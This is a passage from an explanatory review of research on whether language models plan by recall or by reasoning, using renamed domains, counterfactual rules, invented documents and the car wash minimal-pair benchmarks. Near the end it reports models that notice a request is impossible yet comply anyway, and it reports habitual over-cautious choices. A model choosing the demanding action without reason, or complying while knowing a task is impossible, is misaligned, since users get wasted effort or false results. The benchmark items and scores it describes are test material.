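| GPT-5 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |
| o1 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |

Renaming with random strings reduced o1's successes by two-thirds with an ordinary prompt but by about 1% with the structured prompt. The model and the type of problem were the same, so the lost two-thirds can't have been a fixed share of plans that o1 could produce only by recall.

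Goh and colleagues think the code-like layout leads a model to treat the strings as program variables instead of trying to read them as language. This would explain why random strings became easier for o1 than misleading words. But the structured file also states what each action is for, which PDDL's designers would have called advice to the planner rather than a description of how the domain works. These statements may have helped by restoring guidance that the original names gave.

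Some of the increase could come from the testing method. The structured prompts included a solved example, while the ordinary score was the better of the results with and without one. For the random-string version, the researchers also wrote a more lenient program for reading answers, which ignored stray symbols and extra words. For example, it accepted lines with the ordinary word "stack" next to the random string. Lenient reading is unlikely to account for all of a 66-point rise, but a fair comparison would have graded both prompts the same way. The structured prompt did little for GPT-4o, which still solved fewer than 6% of the renamed problems.

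Feedback from outside the model can also make up for part of the loss. In *Lexical-Prior-Free Planning*, Du, Wang and Hashimoto (2026) put GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini in a loop with programs that simulate each plan, find the first error and choose a type of repair. The three models solved between 0% and 19.1% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems on their own and between 46.2% and 48.0% in the loop. Since such different models scored within two points of one another, the loop probably accounts for much of their success. The ordinary language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, tended to break the preconditions of individual actions, while o1-mini had more trouble reaching the goal, so renaming evidently interferes with different models at different points.

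A large loss after renaming still shows that a model's performance depends on the words used in the task, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model with unfamiliar names. But the loss doesn't measure the percentage of plans that the model retrieved.

### When a model succeeds anyway

A small loss doesn't prove that a model reasons from the rules alone. In the equation, *L* is also zero when *r* = 1 and *a* = 1, which describes a model that retrieves every plan and can still do so after renaming. DeepSeek-R1 recovered the ordinary meanings of strange names from the rules around them. A model could do the same in its reasoning text, then recall a plan for stacking blocks and translate it back into the new names.

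Recognising a domain from its rules and translating a plan without mistakes both take some reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also gives some evidence that models do more than recall. It reports that reasoning models do better on renamed Blocksworld at least partly because they build up representations of the problem as they work. But a model can use a good representation to find a familiar plan.

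Renaming can't rule out recall, because a stored plan still works once it is translated into the new names. A model that recognises the structure can make that translation without checking any preconditions, and the validator will accept the result.

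## Rules that contradict common sense

A stored plan can still work after the terms in a problem are renamed, but not when a rule contradicts the plan. Suppose the description of the milk problem keeps its ordinary words but lets a person take the milk only while the fridge is closed. The person can now solve the problem in two steps, by taking the milk and putting it on the table. The usual plan fails because the person can't take the milk after opening the fridge.

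### What an error can show

With this rule in the prompt, the way a plan fails can point to its source:

| Plan | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Take the milk, put it on the table | valid | the model used the stated rule |
| Open the fridge, take the milk, close the fridge, put the milk on the table | fails at step 2 | the model wrote the usual procedure |
| Put the milk on the table, take the milk | fails at step 1 | the model lost track of the state |

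Under renaming, a wrong plan doesn't show whether the model relied on recall, because recall and reasoning would both lead to the same plan in new words. A contradictory rule makes the two plans differ. It also keeps the text easy to read and the facts easy to track, which rules out several explanations for a low score other than recall. The names still suggest a plan to try first, which is now wrong. A model that reasons may waste tokens on that plan, but checking the preconditions should stop it from submitting it. The misleading names in Mystery Blocksworld also conflict with their rules, but no familiar plan made of attacking and succumbing competes with the right one.

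An error that matches common sense doesn't prove recall. The model might have misread "closed" as "open", or assumed the rule was a typo and followed what it thought the writer meant, which would often be sensible in a real kitchen. A tester therefore needs evidence that the model understood the strange rule.

### GPT-4 in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this logic to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. They wrote a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that maps an input to an output under conditions *w*. For addition, *w* includes the number base. 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9, but the method of adding digits and carrying is the same. A solver with a general method should do about equally well under both sets of conditions if the two versions are equally hard.

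For each task, the researchers also asked an easier question to check that the model had understood the changed conditions. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes next after a given one. These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual conditions | Changed conditions | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
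| Working out what a program prints, with lists numbered from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Logic problems, with premises that fit or violate common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

In chess, GPT-4 could always name the squares where the swapped pieces started, but its judgments of the openings were hardly better than chance. It evidently knew the new rule but could not reliably use it.

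It is hard to make two versions of a task equally difficult. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But the researchers' results for base 8 largely resolve this concern. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Adding in base 8 isn't much easier than adding in base 9, but programmers use base 8 far more often, so GPT-4 had probably seen much more of it.

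GPT-4 could do better than these scores suggest. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stressed the remaining gap. The 50-point rise seems at least as important, because it means that much of the original gap reflected GPT-4's default behavior rather than the limit of its ability. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, partly because models that did well under the usual conditions also tended to do well under changed ones.

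To make a premise false in their logic problems, they replaced one word with another, so a problem about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could swap the words back, solve the familiar problem and give the same answer, much as it could translate a renamed plan. This may be why the logic scores fell less than the others. Contradicting common sense is therefore a good test of reasoning only when it changes the right answer.

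Common sense still affected the answers. On the original logic problems, all four models tested were right more often when the correct answer agreed with their real-life beliefs about the conclusion. A system that used only the premises would not show this pattern. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar effect in 11 models on several sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 72% when the premises agreed with the models' knowledge and 58% when they conflicted with it.

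### A false premise and true knowledge

A model with a complete domain description can in principle ignore what it knows about fridges, but many "what if" questions require a model to use some of its world knowledge while setting aside other parts. For example, if asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris to answer "Italy".

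Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this combination with yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt told the model to assume one causal link and then asked about another. The assumed link could stand in four relations to what the model already knew:

| Assumed link | Example | Accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) |
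|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | strong, with GPT-5 near 100% |

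Guessing would score 50%, so even a reasoning model appears to have failed on the contradictory premises. But a model that relied only on stored knowledge would score 0% if that knowledge always gave the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as switching between the stored fact and the one given in the question, which fits a score in the middle better than pure recall does.

The questions may have caused some of the errors. Someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still deny that it helps cacti, because too much water rots them and the premise doesn't change that. The direct prompt also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". Planning tasks have an advantage here because a validator can check whether a plan follows from the stated rules, so nobody has to guess which real-world facts are still meant to apply.

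Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed fact. These models failed in the opposite way from GPT-4o. They quickly learned to repeat whatever the changed fact mentioned, even when it was irrelevant to the question. When the researchers mixed questions with a changed fact into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question, so the models' design did not cause the difficulty. A model could also pass some contradiction tests by following any odd statement in the prompt, so testers should include odd rules that don't affect the right plan.

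### When lava is safe

In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game by Arvi Teikari, players can make rules that contradict common sense. The rules of each level appear on the board as word blocks, such as WALL, IS and STOP. Three blocks in a row form a rule, and the player can push them to break it or make another. For example, walls no longer block the way once the player breaks up WALL IS STOP, and forming ROCK IS YOU gives the player control of the rock.

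In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a three-tier set of levels from the game. In the first tier, the rules agree with common sense, so walls stop you and keys open things. In the second, they contradict it, as in LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU. In the third, the player has to change the rules partway through, for example by making walls passable to escape and then undoing that change to block a pursuer.

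Before asking any model to play whole levels, the researchers measured which way it leaned when it had to choose a single move. They prepared 45 scenarios and marked two moves in each, the one that the current rules required and the one that ordinary associations favored, such as walking around lava that was in fact safe. The model didn't write any reasoning. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each move as its next word and computed

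Δ*P* = *P*(move that fits the rules) − *P*(move that fits prior knowledge).

The score can run from −1 to +1, and zero means that the model found the two moves equally likely. Each scenario came in two formats. One stated the rule in plain language, as in "The rule is: 'Wall is You'", and the other wrote the rules as assignments in code and asked which action the game's transition function allowed. These are the average scores:

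| Model | Parameters | Plain language | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | +0.48 | +0.10 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | +0.09 | +0.25 |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | −0.16 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | −0.18 | +0.29 |

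Llama-3-70B's score of −0.18 means that the move fitting prior knowledge was on average 18 percentage points more probable than the move fitting the rules. The probabilities could have been 43% and 25%, for example, or 19% and 1%. With the rules in code, the score was +0.29, so the move fitting the rules was on average 29 points more probable. Neither score is a success rate, and the average of −0.18 doesn't show in how many of the 45 scenarios the model preferred the wrong move.

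The scenarios were the same in both formats, so Llama-3-70B must have been able to use the strange rules to some extent. Xu and colleagues think that words like "lava" trigger the model's associations in plain language but serve only as labels in code. Goh and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why o1 handled random strings so much better when the rules were in a code-like file. The code format may also have made it clearer that nothing outside the stated rules counted.

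In the plain-language format, the larger models in each family did worse. Xu and colleagues infer that more training gives a model stronger associations that are harder to override. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. The two larger Llama models differ by less than 0.03, on 45 scenarios, and all the Qwen models favoured the rules in both formats. The best score in the table came from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in plain language. It is unlikely to have understood the rules better than a model with 70 billion, so a positive score can probably arise without any reasoning, perhaps because a weak model has few associations with lava to override.

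The models tested were also fairly old open models that answered immediately. A reasoning model can write out the rule, identify it as odd and correct its initial answer. Measuring next-word probabilities doesn't allow for these steps.

### Whole levels with newer models

The same study includes newer models that could reason before answering. They received the map as text, with a list of the active rules, and had to write out all the moves. The table gives the share of levels solved, from 45 levels in each of the first two tiers and 50 in the third:

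| Player | Familiar rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to find the moves | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 96% | 82% | 78% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 79% of its successes when the rules contradicted common sense. People lost 14%, which gives a rough idea of how much harder those levels were in themselves. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced names with random strings, Gemini 3 Pro lost only 13% of its successes. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including whether the model has to read a map drawn in characters, but they suggest that a model can plan well with meaningless words and still plan poorly with words whose usual meanings conflict with the rules.

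These success rates don't show why the models failed. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to prior knowledge, as when a model keeps treating a passable wall as an obstacle. But a model that accepted the rule and then miscounted squares would also fail. They reproduce an example of Gemini's reasoning in which it correctly explains that under ROCK IS YOU the player loses control of Baba, the usual character, and has to move the rock to the flag. An analysis of the wrong moves, like the one in the milk table, would have shown how often models failed because they followed the familiar rule.

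The models also had a low limit on reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Pro used about 2,100 per level when the rules contradicted common sense, up from 1,400 when the rules were familiar. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached its limit of 16,000. Corrêa and colleagues allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro four times that limit.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the rules of a level as a Python program, and left the choice of moves to a search program. Their training examples came in pairs with the same map and opposite rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so the model could not predict the right program from the map alone. This system solved 93% of the levels with familiar rules and 76% of those with contradictory ones. With ordinary training examples, it solved 89% and 60%. The paired examples helped more on the levels with contradictory rules, as one would expect if they taught the model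 to read the rules. Because the language model did no planning, the result adds to the evidence for dividing the work but does not show that training makes a model plan better.

### Reasoning models and strange conditions

Other tests show that reasoning models can revert to the familiar version of a problem. *Baba is LLM* (2025), an earlier study of the same game, found that they still had difficulty reasoning about changing rules. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that could follow instructions but overrode unusual conditions in altered puzzles. For example, they treated a simplified card-guessing problem as a more complicated one with two cards. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), rules contrary to fact cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning from 74.8% to 41.2%. In its reasoning text, the model recited what it had memorized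 instead of using the new premise.

More recent models do better, though not perfectly. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models on open-ended questions about what would happen under an imagined premise. The rate of "premise drift", where an answer strays from the premise, was 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The questions call for long essays that no program can check, so these figures don't translate into a failure rate for plans, but they suggest that the strongest models usually stick to a strange premise.

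Some game tests have strange rules that the player must discover by trial and error. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player get promoted and hard work doesn't. In Mars, a game world that *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) describes, cows may attack and a table may require two diamonds. A model that keeps working hard for a promotion may never have found the rule, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it would use a rule stated in the prompt. Even after discovering the rules, agents in *Learn2Play Bench* had trouble turning them into a good strategy.

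### Real and invented entities

In an experiment that did not involve planning, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, looked directly for remembered answers among a model's errors. They took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every document with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Hand-written constraints kept each version consistent, so that the injured and the dead still added up to the number of casualties. The questions needed the same reasoning as before, but many now had different answers.

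All nine models did worse on the invented documents, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points across all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.8 times as many errors. The largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required an inference other than a calculation.

If the models had been recalling answers instead of reasoning, their wrong answers should often have been the real fact, such as the true year of a moon landing when the document described an invented space program. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions were the real fact. This is some evidence against simple recall, but with every name changed, little in the document would prompt a model to recall the real fact, so even a model that relied heavily on memory might not give it.

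The models' high accuracy on the invented documents is better evidence, because no model can have stored the launch date of a newly invented mission. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, far less than it would have if the models could only recall. Familiarity still helped every model on those questions, but the experiment doesn't show how. A known name may be easier to keep track of, or the model may use a remembered fact to confirm an answer it has worked out.

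Longer reasoning didn't remove the advantage of familiar material. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.1 points higher on real documents than on invented ones at its lowest reasoning effort, and 4.4 points higher at its highest. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons step by step, was more accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on reasoning questions, by 12.6 points for invented documents and 15.0 points for real ones.

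A fully invented document is closer to a renamed planning problem than to a contradictory one, because a model has learned no facts about invented people for the document to contradict. Tighidet and colleagues created contradictions by replacing only some of the details, so that a document might give a real person a false date of birth. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced, so the models did worse on half-altered documents than on fully invented ones.

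## Conditions that nobody states

People who ask for help leave out most of the conditions a plan must meet. Someone who asks for milk doesn't add that the fridge must be open first, but a plan that ignores this fails. Unstated conditions test whether a model uses its world knowledge when a plan depends on it, while rules that contradict common sense test whether it can set that knowledge aside.

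### Walk or drive

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said he should walk, although he needed to take the car with him. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to Kévin's Mastodon post, which later drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

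As a domain description, the problem is tiny:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the car wash | person at home | person at the car wash |
| Drive to the car wash | person and car at home | person and car at the car wash |
| Wash the car | person and car at the car wash | car clean |

A classical planner with these three actions would drive and then wash the car. There is almost no ordering to do, so the difficulty is in working out the rules for each action, which the prompt doesn't state.

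Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger trial in which each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose "walk", usually because the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, and 33 were never right. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten, which is odd if the question measures how well a model reasons.

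### Two ways to arrive at "drive"

A model can answer this question correctly for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar model gave the correct answer, "drive," on its first run. Its reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing food to replace them takes energy, and walking 50 meters therefore pollutes more than driving. In all ten repeats, it gave the same argument but answered "walk."

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question inside a long prompt of the kind used in commercial products. A program searched each answer for a recommendation and for any mention that the car had to be there. In one set of 20 answers, six recommended driving and seven mentioned the condition, but only two did both. The sample is small and the program may have misread some answers, but noticing the condition and choosing the right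 action evidently don't always occur together.

A model might also answer "drive" because it tends to pick the more demanding option whenever a question might have a catch. It would then get the car wash question right without considering where the car is. The viral question could also have been in its training data. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that people can no longer use the example because "it's been learned".

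### Pairs that differ in one fact

A tester can tell these explanations apart by removing the condition and checking whether the answer changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, first tried this with the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). In 142 of its 500 prompts, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated condition. Another 141 prompts are rewrites without the condition. In the car wash rewrite, the person only wants to pick up a gift card from the counter, so the right answer is to walk.

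On average, 14 models gave the right answer in all ten attempts on 69% of the prompts with a hidden condition, but on only 51% of the rewrites in which the condition didn't apply. This looks like a habit of caution, since a model that understood the condition should also see when it doesn't apply. The evidence is weak, though, because the rewrites changed too much, differing in length from the originals by ten words on average, and because the language model that graded the answers had been told what each question tested. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues use HOB only to show how widespread the problem is. They also no longer treat its first headline figure, that no model exceeded 75%, as a measure of how well models notice hidden conditions, because it mixed prompts of every type.

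CORE-100, built for the revision, is a stricter set of 100 scenarios. Each scenario contains a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one relevant fact, which reverses the right answer. The goal and the two options stay the same, and the prompts' lengths differ by no more than two words. In a pair about washing a car, for example, the car might be parked at home in one prompt and already at the car wash in the other. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to prefer the same action. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

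The researchers then count how often a model chooses the demanding action, such as driving, in each version. Selectivity is the difference,

*S* = *p*(demanding | condition applies) − *p*(demanding | condition removed).

A model scores 0 if it always chooses the demanding action (1 − 1), always takes the easy option (0 − 0), or chooses between them at random (0.5 − 0.5). Only a model that changes its choice to fit the changed fact can approach 1.

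Li and colleagues ran ten models on CORE-100 in July 2026, with seven attempts at each prompt:

| | Demanding action when the condition applies | Demanding action when it is removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
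| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action every time a condition applied, which would put it first on an ordinary test. But it also chose the demanding action in 18% of its answers when there was no reason to, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, which moves it from seventh of the ten models to ninth. If we count only each model's most common answer to each prompt, Opus switched correctly in 81 of the 100 scenarios and chose the demanding action in both versions of the other 19. GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63, chose the demanding action both times in 29, and chose the easy one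 both times in 8.

These scores are still high. A model that relied only on habit would score zero, and most of the models correctly changed their answers after an edit of a few words in well over half the scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters, even though the comparison favors the raters because their ratings also decided which scenarios stayed in the set.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, while driving 50 meters to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, and a validator would accept the plan. Opus's caution would therefore do little harm in most household tasks, but it means some of Opus's correct answers could have come from habit.

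### The pull of a short distance

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the condition influenced the decision, using seven open models. They asked about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, then did the same for a coffee shop, where no car has to be present. The models answered immediately, with no reasoning text. From the probabilities of the two answers the researchers computed

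*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when a model favors walking. If the condition settled the matter, *s* would be negative for the car wash at every distance. For the coffee shop, it should start positive and fall as the walk gets longer.

| Model | *s* at 10 m, coffee shop | *s* at 10 m, car wash | First distance at which it prefers driving, coffee shop | The same, car wash |
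|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Every model favored walking less when the car needed washing, so the condition affected all of them. But for six of the seven, it only shifted the curve relating distance to the preference for walking. For Qwen3.5-27B at 10 meters, walking was about 450 times as likely as driving when the errand was coffee and 11 times as likely when it was the car wash. Despite this large change, the model still wrongly favored walking to the car wash. The coffee and car-wash curves had nearly the same shape for every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

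GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly at the shortest distance because it started with a weaker preference for walking, not because the unstated condition influenced it unusually strongly. Averaged over all distances, the condition produced a shift of 2.5, about the same as in Qwen3.5-27B and much smaller than the 10.1 in Qwen3-4B, which still answered "walk". In Wunderlich's trial, which used different wording and asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" in only one of ten runs.

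This is an artificial way to question a model. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop even at 100 kilometers, which it probably wouldn't recommend if it reasoned briefly first. The results also hold only under certain conditions, since four of six models chose the sensible option at every distance in a similar test about carrying a heavy purchase home.

The first version of the paper relied on a more dramatic figure, that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The researchers calculated this ratio by altering each phrase and measuring how far the score moved, but the result depended heavily on the alteration. One method replaced "100m" with "100km" and washing the car with buying a coffee, and there is no reason to think these changes are equally large. With vaguer replacements, the ratio fell from 9.2 to 1.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, and it was 0.5 for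 GPT-OSS-120B, meaning that the goal mattered more for that model. The revised version uses the ratio only as a rough ranking.

### Things that have to be there

The conditions in CORE-100 fall into five families, and the models missed one of them much more often than the rest. The examples in this table come from HOB, which uses the same families:

| Family | Example | Demanding action when the condition applies | When it is removed |
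|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 0.729 | 0.188 |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 0.923 | 0.206 |
| Validity | a car with a flat tire can't be driven | 0.995 | 0.215 |
| Scope | a gas station won't repair a tire | 0.996 | 0.214 |
| Procedural | the store has already closed | 0.997 | 0.280 |

When someone wanted new tires put on their car at a shop across the street, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. In scenarios like this, where an object had to be present, GPT-5.4 chose the demanding action only 47% of the time, although it was right every time in the other four families. Llama 4 Scout chose it 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in the 16 presence scenarios when the condition applied.

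The need for an object to be present may be harder to infer because the prompt contains fewer clues. A flat tire or a closed store is an obvious obstacle once the prompt mentions it, but the need to bring the car follows only from thinking about what will happen at the destination, much as the need to open a fridge follows from thinking about where the milk is.

### Asking a model to look for conditions

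Stating the condition helped the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's from 92% to 97%. Adding an irrelevant clause of the same length and form made almost no difference, so the gain came from the information in the condition.

Prompting models to find the condition themselves worked less well. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions before answering, or to break the goal into steps. After correcting for the number of tests, only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance would explain. That was breaking the goal into steps with DeepSeek R1, which raised its selectivity by 0.04. Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a condition applied, but made the model choose the demanding action more often when none did.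 A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding action 31 percentage points more often when the condition was absent, and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

Some of these instructions would have looked like improvements without the paired prompts. On HOB, instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised its overall score from 51% to 58%, but the entire gain came from prompts with the condition removed. Accuracy fell from 67% to 57% on prompts with a hidden condition, the ones the instruction was supposed to help with.

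Grading can create the same illusion. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to grade CORE-100 answers and gave it a description of the hidden condition. In cases where the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched those of a simple answer-reading program on all 480 responses.

Studies that test only the car wash question report much larger gains from prompting. Jo raised one model's accuracy to 85% with a prompt that made it work through the problem in a fixed structure. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with this structure alone, but only 0% or 30% of the time when the structure was inside longer commercial prompts. Neither study included a version of the question in which walking is right,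 so a prompt that simply made the model say "drive" would have done just as well.

### Is the question fair?

Some people replied that the question was at fault. Asking whether to walk or drive implies that both are possible, and a helpful listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash or that the question is about the distance. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have assumed something like this in Wunderlich's trial, since it advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash. But most of the wrong answers praised walking for its efficiency and didn't mention where the car was.

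People get the question wrong too. Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, answering correctly seven times out of ten. The human figure is hard to interpret because participants only had to press one of two buttons, and some may have pressed at random. If that explained every wrong answer, 57% of participants must have pressed at random, which seems high. Some of those who answered wrongly probably read the question differently or were misled by the distance, as the models were.

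More careful studies suggest that people make fewer mistakes when they take their time, though they still make some. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions meant to be easy for people, four people answered each of 315 draft questions with pen and paper and no outside help. They were right 80.3% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time on the 136 questions the researchers kept after dropping any that fewer than three of the four had solved. These questions weren't about hidden conditions, so the closest comparison for the car wash is still the CORE-100 raters, who were trained and paid, and who chose the demanding action 96.5% of the time when it was needed.

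That last figure leaves out the scenarios on which people couldn't agree. Only 54 of the first 100 passed every check, and the car wash scenario wasn't among them. It failed again after a rewrite, so CORE-100 doesn't include it. Li and colleagues record only that it failed validation, so the problem could be in either version or in the wording. The failure gives some support to people who call the viral question unclear, but it doesn't explain the results on the scenarios that did pass. At least four out of five raters agreed about those, and several models' answers still left out the car.

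### Knowledge that is stored but not applied

Every model in these studies has probably stored the fact that a car has to be at a car wash to get washed. In Wunderlich's trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the user needed to take the car through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk". The model had evidently stored and retrieved the relevant fact, but did not base its answer on it.

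*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests for this pattern on a larger scale. It uses 1,145 requests that common sense rules out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, each surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and refused to carry on. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55% of the time. The pass rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and selected versions that had fooled a strong model.

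Models sometimes pointed out the problem with a request and complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the requests, more often than it refused. Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the model that gave each answer about the same facts outside the original task. More than 90% of the time, the model correctly explained why the request was impossible. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the model has.

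The conclusion is hard to dispute for those answers, but it is also unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The cases where a model did the whole calculation without any sign of noticing the problem are more interesting. They made up 31% of the requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers didn't ask about those facts separately, so some of these cases might reflect real gaps in knowledge.

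Wu and colleagues also found that two models avoided many more of the traps when instructed to check first whether a task was feasible. Every request in their test was impossible, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The instruction may have made the models refuse more often without making them better at telling which tasks are feasible, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the small effects on CORE-100.

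If models often fail to use knowledge they have, that changes what we can infer about recall and reasoning from a wrong answer. Both "walk" and "drive" draw on stored knowledge. The question's wording directly prompts the familiar association "short distances are for walking". To use the fact that supports "drive", the model has to infer that the goal depends on it. Choosing which stored facts matter for a goal is therefore already part of reasoning about a plan, even a single-step plan.

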